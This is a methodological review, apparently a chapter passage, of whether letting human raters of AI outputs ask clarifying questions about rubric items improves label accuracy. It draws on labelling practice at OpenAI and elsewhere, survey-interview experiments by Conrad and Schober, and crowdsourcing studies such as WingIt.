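In OpenAI's early projects, labellers could get advice from both researchers and other labellers. Stiennon and colleagues held office hours and ran a shared chat room where labellers could ask clarifying questions and discuss hard comparisons with each other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues also answered questions in a shared chat room for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes frequent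 Slack contact with labellers. A second labeller often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first had a chance to respond. These accounts cover 2020 to 2022, and OpenAI's procedures may have changed since.

None of these projects had a comparison group that couldn't ask questions, so their agreement figures can't show what effect the answers had. The same applies to Aya, a model that covers 101 languages. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) describe briefing their annotators, then taking questions and discussing ambiguous cases on Slack. They believe this helped calibrate the annotators, but most examples had only one rater, so agreement on those can't be checked.

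Discussion can also raise agreement without clarifying anything. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have settled what a good summary is, or one may have persuaded the other about that pair only, in which case they would be no more likely to agree on the next one.

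In Łajewska and Balog's results, higher agreement among annotators did not mean a closer match to a reference. They measured agreement as the amount of text that every annotator highlighted, divided by the amount that any of them highlighted. Three trained PhD students scored 0.25 in a preliminary study, while three crowd workers per passage scored 0.38 on the same questions in the main study. The crowd workers' highlights overlapped with the students' at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same score that experienced crowd workers got in the preliminary study, before the project began its continuous feedback.

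The workers may have agreed, through discussion, on a reading that differed from the experts'. Or the reference may have been out of date, because the main study used longer guidelines that settled cases the students had judged without them. The researchers changed the selection of workers, the guidelines and the feedback together, so the rise in agreement can't be attributed to the Slack channel either.

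### Prepared answers and free wording

An answerer can send a prepared text or write a reply to the particular question. A prepared answer helps with a scale like the seven-point one that Stiennon and colleagues used to rate the accuracy of summaries. A summary with any claim that was missing from the original post, no matter how small, could score 5 at most. A summary with no incorrect statements or misleading implications earned a 7. It is hard to see what a 6 is for, and the researchers directed confused labellers to a list of frequently asked questions. They had based the list on questions from their first few labellers, so later labellers could find an answer without waiting for a reply.

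Prepared text gives every rater the same answer, but it may not cover a new question. For instance, the definition "irrelevant to safety" doesn't settle how to treat the warning about the kettle's rubber seal. A person can work out what is confusing the rater, but may reveal an opinion about the responses. Two people may also word their answers differently, which can lead raters to choose different labels. This is called an answerer effect.

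A project can combine the two methods by answering a question when it is first asked and saving the answer for anyone who asks later. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, describes this arrangement for annotators who corrected and adapted translations. Each language had a private Slack channel where annotators asked questions, and a document listing the common questions and their answers.

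Sometimes the rubric owner has no answer ready. Łajewska and Balog's workers struggled with passages that answered only part of a question, and with how much surrounding context to highlight. After the project ended, the researchers still listed as an open question whether a blogger's opinion should count as an answer. To reply to a rater who asks about a case like this, the owner has to make a new decision, and other raters have probably already decided the same point for themselves, in different ways.

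### Private replies and notices to everyone

Suppose one of the six kettle raters who misread the item asks about it and gets a private reply. On the next pair of responses of the same kind, she chooses the one with the safety warning, so the raters split five to five instead of six to four. Accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Agreement falls slightly, from 21 of the 45 pairs of raters to 20, because each group of five contains 10 agreeing pairs. A manager who tracks only agreement would conclude that the reply had made the labelling worse.

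All ten raters still see the same rubric text, but one now applies a definition that the other nine have never read. If others ask about other items and also get private replies, each rater may end up with a different rubric. The published text will then match none of them exactly, and nobody will be able to tell which labels depended on which answers.

Sending the answer to everyone avoids this. It also effectively revises the rubric, even if nobody edits the document, because raters will apply the item differently from then on. But a notice works only if raters read it. In a busy chat room, the definition of "unnecessary" may have scrolled out of sight by the time a rater returns from a week's holiday. Putting the definition next to the item is safer because raters will see it whenever they apply the item.

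Łajewska and Balog discussed individual mistakes with workers in private and sent general comments to all the workers after each batch. Before the main study, they held several rounds of discussion with workers who had taken a qualification task, and as a result expanded the guidelines to include a list of tricky cases with advice on each. Discussing one worker's mistake in private is harmless if the guidelines already cover the point, but otherwise the other workers need to be told the rule too.

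### Rubric versions and earlier labels

Labels given before and after raters receive the definition of "unnecessary" follow different rubrics. Suppose 30% of the labels on pairs like the kettle one were given before the definition, and raters chose the response with the warning in 40% of those and 90% of the later ones. Across all the labels, the share is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75, which gives a fitted reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The later labels alone would give ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so keeping the old labels halves the difference.

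If the developer stores the rubric's version number with each label, they can later find the labels made under earlier versions and decide what to do with them. If raters also record a verdict on each item as well as their overall choice, the developer can relabel only the pairs where the clarified item made a difference.

InstructGPT shows why the version of the instructions matters. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when they found them confusing or inconsistent. They also had labellers put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so pooling the two sets would mix answers to different questions. They replaced an item asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required too much speculation about how people would use it, with narrower items, such as whether the output denigrates a protected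 class. An item that needs constant explanation may also be worth replacing with narrower ones.

Few projects describe a full relabelling. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports one, done during an audit of how machine learning papers document their human labels. Five people labelled 164 papers, and the team changed its coding scheme during the work. At least two team members then re-examined every paper under the new scheme. The share of cases where all labellers gave the same answer rose from 67% to 85%.

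Fewer people had to agree in the second round, which could explain almost the whole rise in agreement without any improvement in labelling. If each labeller has an independent 92% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, five labellers will all agree about 66% of the time, and two will agree about 85% of the time. Some papers may have had more than two labellers in the second round, which would weaken this effect. The labellers also saw a summary of the first round's answers, which could have pulled them towards the same label. To find out whether a new definition changed anything, a project should hide the old labels from the people who relabel.

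Practice rounds can bring out some questions before the labels count. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese online comments, annotators first worked through 30 shared examples that included borderline cases. Geiger and colleagues also began with two weeks of practice on papers outside their dataset, but they still had to change the scheme later.

Stiennon and colleagues had an easy way to notice when labellers' criteria changed. Most batches included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, and they tracked how often labellers preferred one kind to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. A project could track a similar set of comparisons before and after it sends out a definition, provided that some of them depend on the item in question. A set without any unrequested warnings would show no change even if every rater had switched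 to the intended reading of "unnecessary".

### "Unsure" options, skips and flags

Some projects let raters signal doubt without providing anyone to answer them. The signal costs little to collect, but each version tells the rubric owner something different:

| Option | What the rubric owner finds out | What happens to the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie | The rater saw no winner, for whatever reason | It counts as a tie |
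| "Unsure" or a confidence scale | The rater doubts the choice, but not which item caused the doubt | The developer keeps it, drops it or gives it less weight |
| Skip button | The rater gave up on the pair | There isn't one |
| Ambiguity flag on an item | Which item the rater found unclear | It stays in the data, and the owner can find it later |

Raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether an item is ambiguous. Łajewska and Balog asked workers how confident they were in their highlights and found no significant relationship between confidence and agreement. They suspect that workers were reporting their familiarity with the topic. In the kettle example, a rater who has just descaled her own kettle might feel very sure of her label even though she has misread "unnecessary".

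Discarding doubtful labels can also weaken the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues recorded confidence on a nine-point scale, low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them still worked better than leaving them out.

Skipping can even increase the error that an ambiguous item causes. Suppose the six kettle raters who misread the item are certain, while two of the four who read it correctly have doubts and skip the pair. The vote goes from six-to-four to six-to-two, and the fitted reward difference moves from −0.41 to ln(2/6) = −1.10. The reward model now favours the response without the warning more strongly, because the only raters who skipped had read the item correctly.

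An ambiguity flag avoids this, since the rater flags the item and still gives a label. She gets no help with the pair in front of her and has to guess. But if the rubric owner reads the flags each evening and sends everyone a definition, raters can use it the next day, and nobody has to be on duty to answer questions. The delay leaves more labels to redo. If nobody reads the flags, raters get no clarification, just as under strict standardisation.

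A project needs separate flags for the prompt and for each rubric item. A single "unclear" box would combine the two problems, and a rubric owner can't settle what an absent user meant. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to skip a task if it was very unclear, and labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. That figure covers what users had typed and doesn't measure how often labellers found the instructions themselves ambiguous.

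### How often papers report training and questions

Papers often don't report whether raters could ask questions. A 2020 audit by Geiger and colleagues covered papers that used machine learning to classify Twitter posts. Of the 74 that collected new human labels, 11 (15%) reported interactive training, in which labellers could get feedback or take part in a dialogue, for instance by asking questions. Videos and detailed written instructions didn't count. The 11 may include projects that gave feedback but took no questions. The other 63 papers contained no information about interactive training, so some of those teams may have answered questions without mentioning it. Geiger and colleagues weren't very worried by the low figure, because many labelling tasks probably need no special training.

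A follow-up audit, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), sampled 200 papers from a much wider range of fields, and 45 of the papers appeared to involve new human labels. The auditors found it hard to decide whether a paper described training, and before discussion they all gave the same answer for only 48% of papers. Disagreements usually arose because some auditors had overlooked a passage, and less often because they had interpreted the same text differently. Explaining what a question means would do little to prevent disagreements caused by overlooked passages.

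*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit, covering 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported training for 18.7% of the tasks. This isn't directly comparable with the 15%, because the audit also counted trial studies and practice with the annotation tool as training, and these needn't involve any dialogue. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the papers. On a test set, its answers about training matched those that human annotators had settled on for 87.5% of tasks. The researchers chose papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", and they warn that this may make reporting look better than it is in the field as a whole.

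Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers omitted details about training more often when people were evaluating a model's output than when they were creating a dataset. Only 34.1% of tasks had publicly available guidelines that were complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. None of the 26 categories in the audit records whether annotators could ask questions or what answers they received. A team could therefore follow all of Kunilovskaya and colleagues' reporting recommendations, publish its guidelines in full, and still leave out every definition it gave raters in a chat room.

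## Accuracy and time in survey interview experiments

Papers on labelling rarely report whether raters could ask questions. Survey researchers have controlled this in experiments by training some interviewers to explain questions and others not to. Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober began a series of these experiments in 1996, using questions from US government surveys. The agencies behind the surveys publish definitions of their terms, which correspond to the intended reading of a rubric item. For example, the definition of household furniture excludes lamps, so someone who has bought only a floor lamp should answer no to a question about furniture purchases, and a researcher can mark a yes as wrong.

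This deliberate choice lets the experiments measure accuracy and not just agreement. According to *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Todays and Tomorrows Surveys*, researchers had studied accuracy too little, although it determines the quality of survey data most directly.

### Five versions of one interview

In the experiment that Schober and colleagues published in 2004, 55 professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents in a government laboratory. Every respondent answered the same 12 questions, four each about work, housing and purchases, which the agencies had already pretested. Respondents answered about fictional people, using a receipt, a floor plan or a description of someone's job. For the furniture question, the receipt might show an end table, a straightforward case, or a floor lamp, a complicated one. Each respondent got six cases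 of each kind, and the researchers rotated the cases so that a question could be straightforward for one person and complicated for another.

The interviewers spent about an hour learning the definitions and took a quiz on them. Each then learned one of five techniques. One group followed strict standardisation and explained nothing. Two groups could clarify a term only if the respondent asked, which corresponds to rater-initiated clarification. The other two used mixed-initiative clarification, so they could also explain a term unasked whenever they thought the respondent needed help. In each pair, one group had to read from the official definition, at least a full sentence at a time, and the other could use its own words. Survey researchers call the free-worded, mixed-initiative version conversational interviewing.

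The researchers defined a request for help strictly. "I'm not sure what you mean by that question" counted, but "Well, I babysit for two families" did not, so an interviewer who could only respond to requests could not help that respondent. In a rating project, the equivalent would be a rater who types "the user never mentioned bleach" in a comment box and gets no reply because she didn't ask anything.

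On straightforward cases, answers almost always matched the official definitions, whichever technique the interviewer used. On complicated cases, accuracy was 27% under strict standardisation, 87% in conversational interviews, and in between for the other three groups. Across the five groups, accuracy rose almost linearly with interview length, by about 7 percentage points per extra minute (r = 0.98). That trend implies accuracy of roughly 55% to 60% for the three middle groups.

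| Who could start clarification | Wording | Accuracy on complicated cases | Median length of interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | None given | 27% | 3.41 minutes |
| Respondent only | Official text | 55–60% (estimate) | 7.83 minutes |
| Respondent only | Interviewer's own | 55–60% (estimate) | 7.43 minutes |
| Respondent or interviewer | Official text | 55–60% (estimate) | 7.62 minutes |
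| Respondent or interviewer | Interviewer's own | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

The 27% accuracy is worse than it may look, because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which respondents could have got right half the time by guessing. The errors were systematic, as most respondents used an ordinary meaning of the word that differed from the official one, much like the six kettle raters who misread "unnecessary". But the researchers wrote the complicated cases to exploit such differences, so the figure doesn't show how often people misread survey questions in general.

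The five groups come from two rounds of interviews, so respondents were not randomised across all five. Schober and Conrad published the top and bottom rows of the table in 1997, from interviews with 43 of the respondents in 1996. The three middle rows come from 1998, with 66 new respondents and different interviewers, and the call centre didn't have enough staff to repeat the earlier conditions then. The gap between 27% and 87% is therefore within one study, but the gain of about 30 points from letting people ask comes from comparing interviews two years apart. The call centre, laboratory, questions and recruitment were the same both times, and timing is unlikely to explain so large a difference, but the exact size of the gain is less certain.

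The 1998 interviews also bear on whether an answerer should volunteer information. On average, the two mixed-initiative groups were more accurate than the two groups that had to wait for a request. But in an earlier report, *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker found no reliable difference in accuracy or time among the two groups that waited and the group that volunteered only the official text. The advantage came from the group that could both volunteer and improvise, where interviewers had to judge what the respondent had misunderstood and put it into words. So the experiment gives little support for a system that sends raters fixed definitions when they seem stuck over one that waits for them to ask.

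### Where the extra time went

Each interview had 12 questions, so the median interview times work out to about 17 seconds per question under strict standardisation, 37 to 39 seconds in the middle groups and 57 seconds in conversational interviews. The longest conversational interview took more than 35 minutes.

Much of this time did not improve accuracy. Schober and colleagues found that conversational interviews used 4.6 times as many words as strictly standardised ones on straightforward cases, and 4.4 times as many on complicated cases. About 44% of the additional talk concerned cases that people would have got right anyway. When interviewers had to wait until respondents asked for help, most of the extra words concerned complicated cases. Letting respondents start the exchange thus directs explanations, if crudely, towards the people who need them.

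### Why permission to ask is not enough

In the four groups where clarification was available, respondents asked for it on 47.0% of the complicated questions and 15.8% of the straightforward ones. So they could partly tell when they needed help, but they didn't ask on more than half of the complicated questions.

Under strict standardisation, respondents asked about only 1.6% of the questions, although they got nearly three-quarters of the complicated ones wrong. So a project manager who gets no questions from raters can't conclude that the rubric is clear. Raters may have learned that nobody answers, or they may not have realised that an everyday word could have a special meaning.

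Receiving unrequested help didn't teach people to ask for more. Respondents asked for help on 34.7% of questions in the mixed-initiative groups and 28.2% in the groups where the interviewer had to wait to be asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, suggest that confident misreadings are only part of the explanation. Other people know they are unsure but find it embarrassing to admit they don't know what "furniture" means, or can't be bothered to work out how to phrase the question.

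A computer can remove the embarrassment and most of the effort of asking for a definition, so they tried the same questions and fictional cases on a screen. Respondents could click on a highlighted term to see its definition. When the instructions said only that definitions were available, people requested them for 23% of questions. When the instructions added that some definitions were essential for a correct answer, people requested them for 81%. Requests were about as common for straightforward cases as for complicated ones. People who knew that the definitions mattered looked them up for most questions, whether or not they felt unsure.

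Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a rater working alone with a web form. It suggests that one sentence in the instructions can matter more than having a help link. It also offers a way to reach raters who confidently misread an item, because a rater who checks every definition will learn that "unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety" even if she never doubted her own reading. The drawback is that everyone reads many definitions they don't need.

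### How good the answers were

In the laboratory, interviewers rarely gave the wrong explanations that critics of conversational interviewing worry about. Schober and colleagues checked 432 exchanges that included some clarification and found the clarification completely accurate in 411 (95.1%). When an interviewer did say something inaccurate, the respondent usually reached the right answer anyway. One interviewer invented a definition of "pay", wondered aloud whether it was right, decided that it was, and only later found the rule that applied, that a university assistantship counts as pay.

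Irrelevant clarifications were more common. Interviewers gave clarification on 340 complicated questions, and on 46 of them they read out or paraphrased only parts of the definition that had nothing to do with the case. Respondents got 33% of these questions right, hardly better than the 27% with no clarification. In one interview, a respondent answering a question about babysitting jobs asked what "part-time" meant. The interviewer read a long passage about regular work, profits, and pay in the form of room and board, and the respondent then had to ask what the question had been.

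Part of the problem in that exchange was that the respondent asked about the wrong word, and an interviewer who couldn't see the case had no way of knowing. A rater in the kettle example could make the same mistake by asking what "warnings" means, get a good definition, and still misread "unnecessary". Hiding the responses from the answerer protects against steering, but it also makes irrelevant answers more likely. The rater can reduce this risk by saying which distinction is unclear, for example whether safety advice counts if nobody asked for it.

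### Interviewers left to their usual habits

Schober and colleagues then asked 11 other interviewers from the same call centre to interview 21 respondents as they normally would. These interviewers learned the definitions but had no training in technique. Their organisation's video training allowed them to clarify a question on request, and they routinely told the researchers that they could.

This permission made little difference. Respondents got 98% of the straightforward cases right and 36% of the complicated ones, which isn't reliably better than the 27% under strict standardisation. The interviews were also nearly as short as the strictly standardised ones, with a median of 4.26 minutes. A rating project could easily get the same result, where raters are allowed to ask questions but their labels are much the same as if they weren't.

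When these interviewers departed from the script, accuracy on complicated cases was 79%. If half of the recorded exchanges involved complicated cases, as the design intended, accuracy was about 20% on the complicated cases where interviewers kept to the script. Clarification alone shouldn't get credit for the whole gap, because the interviewers chose when to step in. They may have done so when a respondent sounded puzzled, and people who reveal their confusion may be easier to help. Some interviewers also went well beyond explaining a word, such as by telling the respondent that the answer would be two bedrooms.

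### Real homes and purchases

Laboratory respondents answered questions about invented cases, half of them deliberately complicated. Clarification would waste time outside the laboratory if people's own circumstances are nearly always straightforward. Conrad and Schober tested this in 2000 with 227 people from a national telephone sample, who answered ten questions about their own homes and purchases. Everyone first had a strictly standardised interview. About a week later, a different interviewer asked the same questions. For this second interview, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to another strict interview and 109 to a conversational one.

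The researchers had no receipts or floor plans to check the answers against, so they counted how often respondents changed their answers between the two interviews. Respondents changed 11.0% of their answers when both interviews were strict and 21.8% when the second was conversational. The 11.0% reflects ordinary lapses of memory and attention, since no interviewer had explained the questions. The other 10.8 percentage points came from the change of technique.

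A clarification can change raters' answers without making them more accurate. Suppose 100 raters label the kettle pair and 40 of them match the intended reading. After a clarification, 22 change their labels. Accuracy rises to 62% if all 22 had been wrong, stays at 40% if 11 had been wrong and 11 right, and falls to 18% if all 22 had been right, although 22% of labels change in each case.

Conrad and Schober therefore also asked respondents who said yes to a purchase question to list what they had bought, and compared the lists with the official definitions. In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the definitions. In the second interviews, the figure stayed at 57% when the interviewing was strict but rose to 95% when it was conversational.

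The lists also show that roughly five in six of the answers that changed after a conversational interview were corrections. When an answer changed from no to yes, 90% of the newly listed purchases belonged in the category. When it changed from yes to no, only 21% of the dropped purchases had belonged there. In the strict group, changes in either direction were about as likely to be wrong as right.

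This is good evidence that explanations helped people apply the official definitions to their own lives. However, respondents listed purchases only when they said yes, so the researchers couldn't detect someone who wrongly said no both times. The conversational interviewers also told people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask questions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of the explanations.

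One respondent said in the first interview that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The interviewer wasn't allowed to say whether the sister counted, and asked how many people she would say lived there. She said five again. In the second interview, a different interviewer, who was allowed to clarify the question, explained that people away at school don't count, and she changed her answer to four.

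Misunderstandings were concentrated on a few points for some questions and spread across many for others. Of the 139 about moving expenses, 130 came from people counting their own travel costs or the hire of a van they had driven themselves. A few extra words in the question would probably have prevented most of these. But people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition of household furniture, and no short rewording could cover them all. A rubric owner could likewise use a log of raters' questions to find out whether an item needs one more phrase or is unclear in many places.

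Conversational interviews took a median of 9 minutes, compared with 5 for strict ones. This 80% increase is far smaller than the threefold increase in the laboratory. People's real circumstances may have been complicated less often, and interviewers calling people at home probably felt more pressure to finish.

### Almost nobody asked

The field experiment is often a poor match for letting raters ask for clarification, because its respondents rarely asked for any. Conrad and Schober transcribed 35 pairs of interviews. In the 17 conversational ones, respondents explicitly requested clarification on 6 of 165 questions (4%). Interviewers gave clarification on 143 questions, 96% of the time without a request.

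If those interviewers had been allowed to explain questions only on request, they would have explained 6 instead of 143, and most of the improvement would probably have disappeared. The figures of 21.8% and 95% therefore support mixed-initiative clarification, but provide little evidence about what happens when raters must ask for every clarification themselves.

In the 1997 laboratory experiment, by contrast, 43% of the clarification on complicated cases came at the respondent's request. Respondents had similar encouragement to ask in both studies, but at home they may have met fewer complicated cases, or been less willing to make an effort for a stranger on the phone. The telephone interviewers also gave them little chance to ask. On 44% of the questions, they gave part of the definition right after reading the question, before the respondent spoke.

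### Explanations that nobody needed

Interviewers can easily avoid judging whether someone has understood by volunteering a definition early, but this can waste time. In the transcribed field interviews, 76% of the questions that interviewers clarified ended with the same answer as before, though some of those explanations may have reassured people who were right.

In *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) coded 111 recordings of face-to-face interviews in Germany and found the same habit. Conversational interviewers seemed to give clarification even when the respondent had shown no sign of confusion. They also used neutral probes, the standard tool of strict interviewing, more often than the researchers expected.

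The German recordings came from an experiment reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018), in which explanations did improve response quality overall, without adding much variation between interviewers. The researchers sampled employed people from a database of official records, according to their description elsewhere, so they could check answers against official values. This avoids one weakness of the American field study, which had to infer accuracy from changed answers and lists of purchases.

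### Questions about opinions

Choosing the better of two AI responses is more like giving an opinion than answering a factual question, such as how many bedrooms a home has. Conrad and Schober warned in 2000 that their results didn't extend to opinion questions, because an explanation might influence the opinion. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun tested conversational interviewing on opinion questions in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (2020), so their experiment is the nearest to preference judgements.

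The respondents came from a monthly University of Michigan telephone survey about the US economy. At the end of a standardised interview that typically lasted over half an hour, 490 of them answered ten of the questions again. Five were factual, such as how many working mobile phones the household had. Five asked for opinions, such as whether the country would have good times or bad times financially over the next year. For 258 respondents, chosen at random, the interviewer could now explain the questions. The other 232 were interviewed under the same standardised rules as before.

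The researchers again counted changed answers:

| Type of question | Changed, strict both times | Changed, clarification the second time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Opinion | 19.7% | 27.8% |
| Opinion, definition of an answer option | 23% | 40% |
| Opinion, definition of a word in the question | 17% | 20% |

All the differences are statistically reliable except the one in the last row, which could be due to chance. Clarification increased changes by a similar proportion for facts and opinions, and it lengthened the second round of questions from 2.41 to 3.42 minutes.

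The results from Hubbard and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that explanations improve answers to opinion questions just as they do for factual ones. They had no record of people's opinions equivalent to the purchase lists, so they couldn't check whether explanations had moved people towards the intended meaning or only changed their answers. To argue that people had moved towards the intended meaning, they rely on the field experiment from 2000, where the lists concerned telephones and furniture.

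There are several other ways to get the same numbers. The introduction to the conversational version told people that surveys sometimes use ordinary words in unusual ways, which could make anyone reconsider an answer. People were also less settled in their opinions to begin with, since nearly a fifth of those answers changed within a single phone call when nobody had explained anything. And some definitions replaced the question with a different one. The interviewers' script defined driving while drowsy as "extremely risky" if it caused an accident every time. Someone who had picked that option in its everyday sense would have to choose a lower one after hearing the definition, without having changed her mind about drowsy driving at all. (The overall pattern survived when the researchers left this question out.)

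A change like that makes labels more accurate in a prescriptive task, where raters apply the rubric owner's meaning, but it spoils the measurement in a descriptive one, where they apply their own.

Explaining the answer options changed many more answers than explaining the question did, perhaps because a respondent who learns what an option means can just pick another one, while a respondent who understands the question differently has to think it through again. Preference labelling has many such options, including "slightly better", "significantly better" and the points on a helpfulness scale. The evidence is thin because it covers only five opinion questions, but it suggests that rubric owners should define their scale at least as carefully as their criteria.

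The recordings also give some evidence about when to explain. Some interviewers often gave a definition before the respondent could speak. When they did, 24% of answers changed, compared with 35% when the same interviewers first waited for a pause, a hesitation or a question. People who hesitate are more likely to have misunderstood, so waiting directed more of the explanations to people who could use them, though it didn't necessarily make the explanations better. Interviewers who scored well on a test of reading emotion from tone of voice almost never gave early definitions, and they finished in 2.99 minutes instead of 3.49, with about the same share of changed answers.

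### From interviews to rating

How much accuracy a rating project could gain depends first on its share of complicated cases. In the laboratory, clarification did not change accuracy on straightforward cases, but raised it on complicated ones by 60 points in conversational interviews and by about 30 when people had to ask. Nobody has tested whether raters would respond in the same way. If they did, and half the pairs were complicated, as in the laboratory, overall accuracy would rise by 30 points with mixed-initiative clarification and by about 15 with rater-initiated clarification. If one pair in ten were complicated, the gains would be 6 points and about 3. A rubric owner can estimate the share by labelling a sample of pairs and counting those for which the wording doesn't settle the answer.

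Clarification should also add less time per answer in rating than in interviews, because raters apply the same item to many pairs. A one-minute exchange before 100 pairs adds less than a second to each. We can't tell from the experiments how long a rater would remember the definition, or whether she would extend it to cases the owner hadn't considered.

Many raters have read guidelines and worked through practice examples, whereas the survey respondents had no training in the official definitions. Training will have removed some of the raters' misreadings, leaving fewer for clarification to correct. It might also make raters more confident in the misreadings that remain and less likely to ask about them.

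Interviewers could hear when a respondent was having difficulty. *Conversational Interviewing*, Conrad's collection of research summaries, includes a 2012 study in which hesitant answers were less reliable than fluent ones, both face to face and by telephone. A web form doesn't record spoken hesitations, though it could record a long delay. However, a rater working from written text can keep the item and its definition on the screen together, and won't lose track of the question while someone reads out a long definition.

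Finally, a survey answer usually depends on a single concept, while a preference label compares two responses on several items at once. In the furniture question, a person who learns that lamps don't count only has to change yes to no. In a comparison, the clarified item may not decide the outcome. If response A also gave a dangerous quantity of vinegar, every rater could learn what "unnecessary" means and still choose B.

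## Experiments with annotators and crowd workers

In the most direct experiment, all raters of AI outputs would get the same rubric, a randomly chosen half could ask questions about it, and researchers would check both groups' labels against the intended reading. No such experiment appears to exist, even among papers from 2025 and 2026, although a paper on another topic could include a small one in its appendix.

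Two recent papers come close to this topic. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* describes a suitably structured experiment. For two collections of quotes, five crowd workers labelled each of 200 quotes without help, and the researchers compared their labels with those of workers who saw a language model's suggestions, displayed in one of three ways. But in a rating project, suggested labels would steer raters towards particular answers without explaining what the labels mean. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models, deals with unclear guidelines for the human experts whose labels serve as the standard for AI judges. It recommends screening each draft of the guidelines for eight kinds of flaw before any expert sees it, and claims that this closes most of the gaps. The claim is based on practice, without a comparison group.

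The controlled evidence comes from older crowdsourcing research, in which people on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk do short tasks for small payments. The person who posts a task is called the requester and corresponds to the rubric owner. The tasks, such as looking up a film's release date or deciding whether a picture shows a dog, are simpler than comparing two AI responses.

### Questions answered during the task

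*WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) is the closest match because one of its groups couldn't ask anything. Manam and Quinn wrote 34 web-search tasks with 65 deliberate ambiguities. One task asked when the Harry Potter movie came out, without saying which film. Others left out units or a date format, or named a product that doesn't exist, such as a "Samsung Chromecast".

The researchers randomly assigned workers to five versions, and 304 people took part. In the baseline, workers had the instructions but could not seek clarification, as under strict standardisation. In the other four versions, they could either ask a question or edit the instructions, and had to include their best guess at what the requester meant. In two of these four, workers then waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct the guess, while in the other two they carried on as if it were right. Later workers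 on the same task could see the earlier questions and answers, or the edits. Manam and Quinn played the requester themselves.

| What workers could do | Accuracy | Planted ambiguities guessed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither ask nor edit | 39.2% | – |
| Ask, then rely on their own guess | 41.2% | 13 of 65 |
| Edit, then rely on their own guess | 40.2% | 10 of 65 |
| Ask, then wait for the requester | 62.7% | 25 of 65 |
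| Edit, then wait for the requester | 63.7% | 24 of 65 |

The percentages and the test statistic are consistent with 102 results per group. On that basis, the 23.5-point gain from asking and getting an answer has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The real margin is probably somewhat wider because some workers did several tasks.

Asking questions achieved almost nothing when nobody answered them. Manam and Quinn observed that workers spotted most of the ambiguities but often chose the wrong meaning. Right guesses helped later workers and wrong ones misled them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the kettle project, a rater might misread the rubric and post "I take 'unnecessary' to mean 'not asked for'" in a shared thread. If the rubric owner never replies, everyone who reads the thread may adopt the same misreading.

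The requester's presence may also have helped by encouraging workers to contribute more. They submitted an average of 2.68 questions or edits when a requester was there to reply, and 1.94 when nobody was.

Waiting added a modest amount of time, with a median of 173 seconds in the two versions with a live requester and 136 seconds in the two without. Only the workers who asked and waited took reliably longer than the baseline group. Editing was faster than asking (a median of 139.5 seconds against 191.5) and just as accurate, but it made more work for the requester, because workers also rephrased sentences and corrected grammar. None of these figures includes the requester's time. Manam, Thomas and Quinn later identified that time as the method's drawback in *TaskLint* (2022), because someone has to stay available until the last task is finished.

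These results may not fully carry over to preference labelling. The tasks had factual answers, and the people who set those answers had also planted the ambiguities, so they always had a reply ready, unlike a rubric owner who has never thought about rubber seals. The tasks also averaged nearly two ambiguities each, which makes them more like the complicated cases in the survey laboratory than an ordinary batch of response pairs.

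Workers also had unusually good reasons to ask. They earned 40 cents per task, plus 10 cents for a guess that matched the requester's intention and 5 cents for a relevant guess that didn't. They also read on screen that the researchers were testing ways to cope with poor instructions. Under these conditions, the number of questions rose by about 0.78 for each planted ambiguity. Survey respondents under strict standardisation hardly asked any questions, and raters who lose money while they wait may behave more like them.

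The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of having better instructions. A worker who asked and waited could have benefited from her own question or from reading the answers earlier workers had obtained. A sixth group, given the finished list of answers but no way to ask, would have separated the two effects. If that group had done equally well, a requester could collect questions from a few workers, publish the answers and stop taking questions.

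### Questions collected before the task

Several systems try something close to letting raters ask about ambiguous items. *Prototype Tasks* (2017) describes a rule on the crowdsourcing platform Daemo that sends every new task first to three to seven paid workers, who attempt it and comment. The requester then revises the task before publishing it. In a field experiment, revised tasks produced higher-quality work than the original versions.

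Clearer wording may account for only part of that improvement. Some workers reported gaps in the instructions, such as what to do when a web page couldn't answer the question. Others complained about bad grammar, links they couldn't click, and 40 minutes of work for three cents. A requester who acted on all these comments would have changed the interface and the pay as well as clarifying the instructions. *Prototype Tasks* therefore supports trying a task out on a few people first, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from clarification.

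A small trial, like a pretest of survey questions, reveals only the problems in the cases it includes, as Manam and Quinn point out.

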